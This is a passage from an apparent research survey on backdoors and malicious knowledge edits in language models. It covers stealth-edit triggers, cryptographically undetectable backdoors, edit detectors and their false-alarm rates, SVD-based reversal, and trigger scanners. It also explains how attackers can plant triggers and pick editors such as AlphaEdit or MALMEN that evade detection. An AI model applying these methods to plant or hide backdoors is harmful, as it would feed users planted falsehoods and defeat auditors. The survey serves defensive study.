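An edit that random test prompts almost never activate will also almost never affect ordinary users, if their prompts resemble the tests. Stealth edits therefore suit an attacker who can supply the trigger, either by typing it or by hiding it in text that the model will read. Sutton and colleagues warn in particular about models that can run code or write to databases, where one activation could do serious damage. Someone who wants to mislead the public about vaccines needs an edit that many questions activate, and a tester who asks about vaccines would find it.

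A narrow trigger is also fragile. Sutton and colleagues discarded triggers that also worked when typed correctly, so a chatbot that corrected spelling before passing each prompt to the model would restore the normal answer, even if nobody knew about the edit. Correcting spelling wouldn't stop a trigger that is an unexpected but correctly written sentence. Sutton and colleagues did not test defences of this kind.

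### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester who has the model's weights could study them and search for the trigger step by step, instead of picking prompts at random or from a fixed list. For some networks, cryptography rules out this approach too.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver an accurate model and keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

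One of their constructions can add such a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the network beside the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. To find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, and no known efficient method can do that, even with access to the weights. Retraining may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

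Someone who reads the weights could still notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. Their other construction does hide the backdoor from a person with the complete weights and training data, but it covers only a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) )

Here the trainer draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to any input changes the sign of every cosine. This changes the sign of the sum and flips the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks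 with one hidden layer that use ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. In the cosine network, anyone who has both an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector.

None of this hides a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model, which has many layers, all of them trained. Later work has come only somewhat closer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks if the first layer is random and stays frozen, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Under these conditions its guarantee is stronger, because the honest and backdoored weights follow nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. But the backdoor only lets its owner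 find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is much weaker than planting a false answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models by scrambling programs so that nobody can read them. They call it far from practical, and even its honest models must contain scrambled programs.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically secret when the rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. Training on those labels amounts to learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used could repeat the training and obtain the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails. In experiments on four models with seven to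 nine billion parameters, an easy secret rule became learnable for attacker and defender together, while both stayed at chance on a hard one. The proof does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, such as stealth edits, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

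Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose a user wants 37 + 45 modulo 100 and doesn't trust the program on that question. The user draws a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80, which is 17, and for 45 − 80, which is 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82, the right answer. The user never asks the original question, only questions that look random. If the program's errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

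Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a number as a nearly linear function of their inputs. To check the prediction at one point, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, gets the model's predictions there and extends the line. If the model gives 5 two units away and 3 one unit away, the value at the point itself should be 1. Repeating this and taking the median keeps a few corrupted answers from affecting the result. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but the process amplifies small errors in the model's answers. The researchers prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

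In each case the defender gets a prediction that is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The defender doesn't need access to the weights, but must know that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Language has no known pattern of this kind, and a user cannot work out where the Space Needle is from answers to random questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with broader patterns that are common in real data.

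Averaging a model's answers over slightly altered versions of the input is a simpler defence, but an attacker can corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that such averaging works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can make larger alterations. Similarly, a majority vote over several wordings of a question might defeat a stealth edit tied to one prompt, but it would fail against a codebook entry whose radius covers all the wordings.

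### What the proofs leave out

These proofs assume the defender has only the suspect model. They do not limit what the defender could learn by comparing the model's weights with those of a clean copy. A stealth edit in an existing layer changes one key and one value, so this comparison would expose it however rare its trigger is. The comparison would also expose the signature checker.

The cryptographic results are strongest when no clean copy of the model exists. The bank's model came from the dishonest company, and the bank couldn't check it against an honestly retrained one, because randomness in training would make the weights differ anyway. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company trained the model as agreed, although producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the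 training. An attacker who edits a published open-weight model is in a weaker position, because defenders can often still download the original and compare the two.

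## Experiments that classify answers as edited or unedited

The theorems on stealth edits limit the chance that a tester asks a question that activates an edit, and a tester who does ask one must still recognise that the answer comes from an edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* made this a classification task, in which a classifier is given an edited model and a prompt that gets it to state a fact, and must decide whether the fact comes from the original training or from a later edit. Fact-checkers and hate-speech filters can catch some bad answers, but each needs its own definition of harm and its own data. An edit detector would ideally work for edits on any subject. It would also let a developer tell whether a falsehood came from tampering or from bad training data.

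### The detector and its scores

The researchers used ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN to edit sets of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, taking the facts from CounterFact and from zsRE, a dataset of factual questions. ROME and MEND made each edit separately on the original model, while MEMIT and MALMEN made all 1,000 at once. A real auditor wouldn't know the attacker's wording, so the researchers tested only reworded prompts. They kept only the edits that still worked on those prompts, between 127 and 878 out of 1,000, so the results don't cover edits that failed.

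The detector's inputs are the hidden state, which is the vector that the model's last layer produces at the final token of the prompt, and the 1,000 highest probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Both go into AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees and trains each new one by giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. The researchers trained it on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, then tested it on different facts, half of them edited.

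They scored it in three ways. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of edited facts that raise an alarm. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
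| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

As a check, the researchers trained the same classifier on answers from the unedited models, and it scored between 46% and 50%.

The lower scores in the table are worse than they look, because a detector that always raises an alarm gets an F1 of 67% on a set that is half edited (50% precision and 100% recall). MALMEN's F1 of 62% on GPT-J corresponds to an accuracy of 62%, and MEND's 53.6% to an accuracy of about 55%.

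Probabilities were more dependable evidence than hidden states. With hidden states alone, the detector scored between 48% and 63% on MEND and MALMEN edits. With probabilities alone, it scored at least 65% on every editor. On MEND edits of CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, it scored 73.0% with probabilities alone, much better than with both kinds of evidence together, but the precision and recall behind that score imply that it also flagged about 59% of the unedited facts.

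A detector for ROME edits needs very little training data. Using only probabilities, it reached an F1 of 94.5% on GPT-J and zsRE after training on ten examples. For MEMIT edits in the same setting, it reached 85.4% with 50 examples and at most 87.2% with more.

### Confident answers and what causes them

ROME edits are easy to detect because the model gives the new answers unusually high probabilities. ROME searches for a layer output that makes the model produce the new fact, and this search tends to make the new answer far more probable than the answers the model learned in training. In plots of GPT-J's top probabilities on CounterFact, the facts chosen for editing and the other facts had nearly identical curves before editing, with one peak close to zero and another at about 0.3. After ROME edits, the second peak moved to the right for the edited facts. MEMIT, which spreads its change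 over several layers and many facts, moved it less.

ROME edits become detectable at about the layer they change. In GPT-J, where ROME changes layer 7, a simple classifier trained on hidden states from a single layer began to beat guessing at layer 7 or 8. In GPT-2 XL, where ROME changes layer 19, the classifier began to beat guessing at that layer. The signal grew stronger in later layers and weakened slightly at the last one. For ROME edits of CounterFact facts in GPT-J, the second-to-last layer gave an F1 of 90%, compared with 85% for the last layer, which the main detector uses. The researchers suspect that locate-and-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT make the model settle on its answer earlier than usual, which often coincides with high probabilities.

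Edits made with MEND and MALMEN, which use a trained network to predict the weight change, are hard to detect for different reasons. MEND raises the model's confidence about as much as ROME does, but it also raises confidence in facts that nobody edited, so the edited ones don't stand out. MALMEN hardly raises confidence at all. The researchers also point out that these methods generally change the last few layers, which leaves fewer layers where the edit can affect the hidden states.

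MEND and MALMEN, the two editors that are hardest to detect from single answers, also did the most damage to neighbouring facts. On CounterFact, the unedited GPT-J answered 81.0% of the questions about other facts correctly, compared with 79.4% after ROME edits, 70.4% after MEND and 66.2% after MALMEN. Comparing an edited model with a clean copy could reveal this damage. MALMEN also planted CounterFact falsehoods less reliably. On GPT-2 XL, only 127 of its 1,000 edits worked on the reworded prompt.

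### New models, new datasets and shared answers

Training the detector requires a list of facts known to be edited, which the victim of an attack doesn't have. But the victim can download the original model, edit a copy and train the detector on that. To see whether this works, the researchers trained detectors on edited versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and tested them on edits to instruction-tuned versions of the same models. F1 was 91% to 95% for ROME, 71% to 79% for MEMIT and 70% to 76% for MALMEN, about the same as before. This test didn't include MEND.

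In these experiments, the edits came after the fine-tuning. If an attacker publishes an edited model, its users may train it further, and the experiments don't show whether the unusual confidence would remain after this training.

The researchers then also changed the dataset, training on facts from one and testing on facts from the other:

| Base model and editor | Trained on CounterFact, tested on zsRE | Trained on zsRE, tested on CounterFact |
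|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-J, MALMEN | 63.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MALMEN | 62.1% | 6.8% |

When the detector had seen only zsRE facts, it could still detect ROME and MEMIT edits, but it scored only 25.9% and 6.8% on MALMEN edits in the two models. If the test sets were half edited, as in the main experiment, it caught at most 30% of the MALMEN edits in one model and 7% in the other, however many false alarms it raised. The researchers attribute the low scores to MALMEN's changes being specific to the dataset. An attacker's facts won't come from either dataset, so this is the more realistic test for MALMEN.

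A harder test gave each edited fact an unedited partner with the same answer. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin is paired with the true statement that Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin. The F1 score for MEMIT edits in GPT-J fell from 88.7% to 71.3% on zsRE and from 77.9% to 72.8% on CounterFact. Part of the original score may therefore have come from recognising answers typical of edits. A classifier could easily learn these answers because the last layer's hidden state largely determines the next word.

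### Ten edits among 10,000 answers

In all these tests, half of the facts were edited. In a real model, edited facts would be rare, so even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

The best result was for ROME edits of zsRE facts in GPT-J, with a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%. On a set of 1,000 edited and 1,000 unedited facts, this detector would catch 974 of the edited facts and wrongly flag about 14 of the unedited ones, a false alarm rate of about 1.4%.

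Now suppose that an auditor checks 10,000 facts, of which an attacker has edited ten. The detector catches 9.7 of the ten on average. It also raises a false alarm on 1.4% of the other 9,990 facts, which is about 138. Only 9.7 of 148 alarms, or about 7%, are real. The same calculation for the other editors, also with GPT-J and zsRE, gives:

| Editor | Edits caught, out of 10 | False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
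|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 9.7 | 1.4% | 138 | 6.6% |
| MEMIT | 9.0 | 12.6% | 1,258 | 0.7% |
| MEND | 8.5 | 23.3% | 2,328 | 0.4% |
| MALMEN | 7.5 | 23.0% | 2,298 | 0.3% |

The detector would still be useful against ROME. It would cut 10,000 facts to a shortlist of about 148 that contains nearly all the planted ones, and a person could check that list in a day or two. Against MEND or MALMEN, the shortlist would have more than 2,300 facts and would miss about 15% of the MEND edits or 25% of the MALMEN edits.

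The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The experiment was too small to confirm such a rate, because the test set for ROME contained 813 unedited facts, and a detector that good would raise less than one false alarm on them on average. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some edits, and the researchers did not report this trade-off.

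### Identifying the type of edit

A detector that flags edits will flag legitimate ones too, so an operator who has corrected 1,000 outdated facts would get an alarm for nearly every correction. Li, Song and colleagues (2024; not the group that built BadEdit) therefore tried to sort edits by purpose in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*. Their classifiers choose between six labels: unedited, an ordinary factual update, misinformation, offensive text, bias, and "behavioural misleading", meaning advice to do something harmful.

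The dataset has 1,432 questions, 1,157 for edits and 275 for unedited answers, and 70% of them were used to train the classifiers. Four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, were edited with three methods: fine-tuning of a single layer, GRACE, and UnKE, which is meant for longer free-form text. Five of the eight classifiers take the model's hidden state as input. The other three use BERT to process the question and answer, and two of these also use the answer's token probabilities, which some commercial services reveal.

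The average F1 score was 74.5%, and the best combination still mislabelled 13.82% of the answers. Unedited answers were the hardest to identify and factual updates the easiest. Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques are not yet good enough to counter malicious edits.

The classifiers may not have been mainly detecting edits. UnKE almost completely failed on two models. Llama 2 gave the planted answer to 2.1% of the questions, compared with 1.2% before editing, and GPT-2 XL gave it to 1.4%, the same as before. Yet a simple logistic regression classifier identified the types of these failed edits with F1 scores of 82% and 81%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that failed edits leave traces too. Another explanation is that the classifiers were partly recognizing the type of question. The bias questions are about stereotypes and the factual ones are about named people or species,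 and both BERT and the hidden state carry that information even when the model has not been edited.

Their test on unedited models fits this second explanation. Every answer should have been labelled "unedited", but the scores fell sharply. The published scores are averages over several labels. Working back from them shows that in 20 of the 24 combinations of model, editor and classifier, the classifier labelled more than 70% of the unedited model's answers as edited. A classifier that goes by topic would make this mistake, and an auditor who used it on a clean model would conclude that most of its answers had been edited.

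The labels also do not separate true edits from false ones. The factual updates come from zsRE and include facts such as the office a politician held. The misinformation consists largely of claims like "cheating on taxes is fine because the government steals." An ordinary-sounding falsehood, such as a wrong location for the Space Needle, resembles the factual updates much more than the misinformation. Nothing in the model's hidden state can show whether a new answer is true, so someone would have to check it against outside sources.

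GRACE was one of the editors, so this is one of the few detection experiments on a codebook. The best classifiers identified the type of GRACE edits with F1 scores between 80% and 84%, depending on the model. The models gave the planted answer 98% to 100% of the time when asked the exact question used for the edit. When Li and colleagues reworded the question, the rate was only 3% to 4%, about two percentage points higher than before editing. An auditor who words the question differently will therefore almost always get the model's original answer and have no edited answer to classify.

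An operator with access to the codebook can tell without a classifier whether an answer is edited, by checking whether the lookup replaced the layer's output with a stored entry. The type classifiers don't help much with finding out what an entry is for, because they need the question as input.

### Detection and reversal in EditRisk-Bench

Mao and colleagues also tested two defences. They tried a small classifier for GPT-2 XL on ROME and MEMIT edits, following the method of *Has this Fact been Edited?*. The same approach recognised IKE edits, which consist only of text in the prompt, from the output probabilities alone, but it had to be trained separately for each editing method.

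The other test was reversal, restoring the model's answer from before the edit. With IKE, an attacker might intercept a user's prompt on its way to a remote model and add the false statement. Youssef and colleagues describe an earlier defence that adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary and tunes their embeddings until they cancel the statement's effect. Mao and colleagues applied prompt-based reversal techniques from that line of work and recovered some of the original answers, more on larger models than on smaller ones. The results were unstable and depended on the prompt's wording.

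They regard weight edits as hard to reverse without the original model. A user with a clean copy can easily restore it, but would lose any legitimate changes made since. Other researchers have tried to undo weight edits using only the edited weights.

### What an auditor has to know in advance

All the detectors except one of Li and colleagues' BERT classifiers use more than the text of the question and answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also read its hidden states. An auditor of a commercial service sees less but may not need much. When *Has this Fact been Edited?* reduced the evidence from 1,000 probabilities to the top ten, most scores changed by less than four points, though the score for MALMEN on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact fell by 9.4. When Li and colleagues surveyed commercial services, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered the top 20 probabilities, and Anthropic's Claude offered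 none.

Knowing the editing method is a more demanding requirement. *Has this Fact been Edited?* trained and tested each detector on the same editor and left transfer between editors to later work. Li and colleagues tested transfer and found that the classifier kept more than 60% of its performance on an unseen editor in 111 of 144 comparisons. By that standard, a detector's F1 could fall from 80% to just over 48% and still count as a success. Logistic regression trained on fine-tuning edits scored only 17% to 42% on GRACE edits, so training on altered weights helped little in detecting edits stored in a codebook. An auditor could train one detector for each known method, but each one would add false alarms. None of the studies tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

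The detectors judge one answer at a time, so a fact that the auditor doesn't ask about goes unchecked, and even a list of 10,000 facts covers a tiny part of what a model can be asked. The form of the question also matters. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compared two ways of asking Qwen2.5-7B about the same edit. After an edit that changed a French actress's mother tongue to English, for example, the model would complete the sentence with "English" much more reliably than it would judge the statement "her mother tongue is English" to be true. An auditor who checks facts with true-or-false questions could therefore miss edits that users would encounter in ordinary use.

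An auditor looking for false facts can at least guess which subjects an attacker would choose, such as vaccines or elections, but has no such advantage with a backdoor. Without the trigger, the model gives its ordinary answer with its ordinary confidence, and the unusual probabilities that expose a ROME edit don't appear. If the backdoor is a codebook entry, an input outside the entry's radius passes through the layer unchanged, so the hidden state and the probabilities are exactly those of the clean model. Even a perfect classifier would label such an answer unedited, because the edit had no effect on it.

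Trying out possible triggers would produce even more false alarms. Suppose that a trigger is one of 50,000 tokens and works in any text, as BadEdit's triggers are meant to. An auditor could insert each token into the same film review and run the detector 50,000 times. At the false alarm rate of 1.4%, this would give about 690 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. The auditor could narrow these down by repeating the test with other reviews, since a real trigger would raise an alarm every time. If the trigger is a pair of words, as in MEGen, there are 2.5 billion pairs, which would take too much computing time to test. If it is an unexpected sentence, as in some stealth edits, the auditor has no list of candidates to try.

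## Experiments that find and undo edits from the weights alone

A method that inspects the weights doesn't need a list of questions, unlike a classifier that judges answers, because the weights contain every edit. An auditor who has a clean copy of the model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model to see only the changes. Otherwise, the auditor has to recognise an edit in a matrix that also stores what the model learned in training.

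### One direction in every row

ROME's update u vᵀ adds a multiple of the same vector, vᵀ, to every row of one matrix. If most of the multiples have the same sign, most rows shift in the same direction and become more alike. Cosine similarity measures how alike two rows are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a matrix has four rows at right angles to one another, and v = (1, 1, 1, 1). One edit adds v to every row. Another adds v to the first two rows and subtracts it from the last two.

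| Row | Before editing | Same sign everywhere | Mixed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 1) | (−1, −1, 0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 2) | (−1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Average similarity of all pairs | 0 | 0.86 | −0.33 |

After the first edit, every pair of rows has a similarity of 6/7, or 0.86. After the second, rows 1 and 2 also have a similarity of 0.86, and rows 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.67. The other four pairs each combine a row that gained v with a row that lost it, and their similarity is −0.87. A matrix with thousands of rows has almost equal numbers of pairs with positive and negative similarity, so they would nearly cancel and the average would stay close to zero.

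*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* found both patterns in real models. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows in ROME's update pointed the same way, while in Llama 3 8B the split was about even. The average similarity in the edited matrix rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018 in GPT-2 XL, depending on the type of fact, and from 0.0002 to between 0.002 and 0.005 in GPT-J. It did not rise in Llama 3. The raised values are small but clearly distinct from those of the unedited layers. An auditor of GPT-2 XL or GPT-J could therefore compute one number per layer and look for an outlier, without a clean copy, a prompt or any training.

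### Inferring what an edit says

Finding the edited layer doesn't reveal the edited fact. The researchers tried to read two parts of that fact from the matrix alone: the relation (the type of fact, such as someone's mother tongue) and the object (the new answer).

For the relation, they compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a simple classifier on 50 matrices per relation. The more relations it had to choose from, the worse it did:

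| Relations to choose from | Random guess | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 99.4% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 56.7% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 64.9% | 57.2% | 26.6% |

For the object, they built a tool called EditScope, which treats the edited matrix itself as the input. The model receives five meaningless tokens that never change, and the researchers swap in one edited matrix after another. They retrain the rest of a single layer until the model outputs whatever object each matrix contains. After training on 600 matrices, they tested EditScope on matrices it had not seen:

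| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4% | 97.6% | 96.5% | 91.2% | – |
| MEND | 99.5% | 99.7% | – | – | – |
| MEMIT | – | – | – | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.9% | – | 2.8% | – | – |

With ROME, accuracy was still between 87% and 99.7% on relations absent from the training set. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the edit makes the new object far too probable. The same excess confidence makes ROME edits detectable by classifiers that look at answers. AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT published in 2025, avoids this overfitting, and EditScope almost never recovered the objects of AlphaEdit edits.

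MEND's edits, which the answer classifiers struggled to detect, were as easy to read from the weights as ROME's.

The researchers describe a defender who has neither the editing prompt nor the original matrix. However, their training examples came from edits to the original model, and a defender who has that model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. EditScope would still help that defender, because subtraction shows where the weights changed but not what the change means. A defender without the original could make the training edits on the suspect model instead, but the researchers did not test this.

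Even if the tool correctly finds "Paris" and the classifier correctly finds "is located in", the auditor still doesn't know that the edit concerns the Space Needle. But the auditor now has a short list of questions to ask, whereas an answer classifier would need thousands.

### Removing the largest components

To undo an edit, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

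W = σ₁ a₁ b₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂ b₂ᵀ + σ₃ a₃ b₃ᵀ + …

Each a and b is a vector of length 1, and σ₁ is the largest size. If an edit is stronger than anything else in the matrix, it will make up most of the first piece, and deleting that piece will remove it.

In the four-row example with the same sign everywhere, the sizes are 5, 1, 1 and 1. The first piece has 1.25 in every position, and subtracting it turns the row (2, 1, 1, 1) into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which is close to the original (1, 0, 0, 0). The match is not exact because the subtraction also removes the original matrix's own small component in that direction. For the mixed-sign edit, the largest size is 4.2 and the others are at most 1, so this method can find an edit that the average similarity misses.

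In GPT-2 XL, the first piece of the edited matrix was almost identical in direction to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The figure was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces. The researchers deleted up to 15 pieces and counted how often the model's next token matched the one it gave before editing. They tested 310 ROME edits on each model, one at a time:

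| Model | Original answer after deleting one piece | Best result | Pieces deleted for best result | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

In most models, the method removes the planted answer more reliably than it restores the old one. Some mismatches with the original answer are harmless, such as when GPT-2 XL's output for David Beckham was "soccer player" before the edit and "footballer" after the reversal. Others are real failures, such as when Qwen2.5 still gave Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

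The defender cannot see when the original answer has returned and so has to guess how many pieces of the edited matrix to delete. A rough guess is good enough for ROME edits because the results level off after about five pieces in the GPT models and ten in Llama 3. Deleting 15 pieces from Llama 3's edited matrix also hardly changed its scores on six general language tests. MEND edits require a more accurate guess. Deleting one piece from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL restored 74% of the original answers, but deleting three restored only 20%.

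The same operation gives a second test of whether someone has edited a matrix. The researchers deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and had the model continue 100 random Wikipedia passages each time. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. For Llama 3, where row similarity fails, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. These are averages, so it isn't clear how often the test would classify a single model correctly.

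### Editors whose changes do not stand out

A low-rank edit is not necessarily easy to detect. For a single fact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each make a rank-one change to every matrix they edit, and anyone with a clean copy of the model can find the change by subtraction. Without a clean copy, the defender has only the sum of the original matrix and the change, and the change stands out only if it is large compared with the original matrix's largest singular values.

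AlphaEdit restricts its change to directions that the keys of existing knowledge barely use, which the researchers believe makes the edit less pronounced. After single AlphaEdit edits, they restored the most original answers by deleting 475 pieces per edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, about 30% and 53% of all the pieces these matrices can have. This restored 81% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3. They checked general ability only after ROME edits with 15 pieces deleted, so it is unclear how well a model works after losing half the pieces of several matrices.

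MEMIT is an intermediate case. Reversal of single edits reached 75% on Mistral-7B and 55% on Qwen2.5-7B. After a batch of 1,000 edits, the best results were 67% on Mistral-7B, with 490 pieces deleted from each edited matrix, and 47% on Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,065 deleted.

AlphaEdit's results matter more to a defender than ROME's because an attacker can choose the editor. If the defender has no clean copy of the model, the attacker can avoid most of the trace by using AlphaEdit, a published method, without knowing how the detector works. The experiments did not test MALMEN, the other editor whose edits were hard to detect from the model's answers.

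### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest pieces removes legitimate corrections along with malicious edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built DualEdit, tried to undo only chosen edits. They assume that each edit uses only some of the entries in the vectors a and b, so shrinking the right entries would remove one edit and leave the others.

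Their method takes the 256 largest pieces of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, or 512 in the larger models, and multiplies each entry of their vectors by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It then rescales each vector to its original length. Because the original model isn't available, the method trains the gates to match a reference model's predictions on the chosen facts. The reference model is the edited model with those pieces deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any token other than the last token of the subject's name, where editors such as ROME store facts.

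Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits in each model and reversed 50 of them together. As a comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back towards the reference model's predictions. These are the results for ROME edits, measured on reworded questions:

| Dataset and model | Original answer: reference model | Original answer: gates | Original answer: re-editing | Other 50 edits kept: gates | Other 50 edits kept: re-editing |
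|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 95% | 96% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 84% | 84% | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 79% | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL | 99% | 97% | 99% | 77% | 47% |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 97% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 77% |
| zsRE, Llama 3 8B | 79% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |

The gates came within six points of the reference model on the chosen facts in every case. They were also much more selective, since the reference model kept only 4% to 37% of the other edits. But the gates can't be expected to do better than their reference, which on Llama 3 failed to restore about a fifth of the original answers. The CounterFact figures also overstate how well the reversal worked, because the edited models already gave the original answer to 21% to 31% of the reworded questions before any reversal.

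Reversing one fact at a time usually worked better than reversing 50. On zsRE facts edited with ROME, the gates restored the original answer in 97% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 96% on Mistral-7B, but 66% on Llama 3, which was lower than in the 50-fact test. Re-editing restored 77% on Llama 3 and kept over 99% of the other edits. For a single known falsehood, an ordinary corrective edit may therefore work as well as the more elaborate gates.

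Both methods did worse against edits that span several layers. On Llama 3 with CounterFact facts, the gates restored 59% of the original answers after MEMIT edits and kept 55% of the others. After AlphaEdit edits, the figures were 50% and 57%.

The method learns from reworded questions, but Jiang and colleagues also tested it on the exact wording used for the edits. With ROME, it restored the original answer in 46% to 59% of cases on CounterFact, depending on the model, and 56% to 80% on zsRE. The edit often remains for users who ask in the attacker's words, so a defender who tests only paraphrases would overestimate the repair.

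Undoing only the chosen edits gets harder as the number of edits grows. After 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with SimIE, a version of ROME adapted to long sequences of edits, the gates restored 92% of the 50 chosen CounterFact facts but kept only 36% of the other edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, they restored 30% and kept 28%. An operator who has made many honest corrections and finds one planted lie among them faces roughly this problem. If the edits were stored in a codebook, the operator could delete the bad entry.

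The defender must first know which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier detector has supplied a list of subjects and relations, and they did not test how the detector's mistakes would affect the result. This requirement is harder to meet for a backdoor, because the defender would need an input that contains the trigger.

### Scanners that search for an unknown backdoor

Some scanners try to find the trigger itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack generates text from the suspect model without a prompt, because the model may have memorised some of its poisoned training examples and may reproduce the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true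 false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case.

The scanner depends on what the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. Comparing the model with a second one, fine-tuned to match its internal activity, did make this text stand out.

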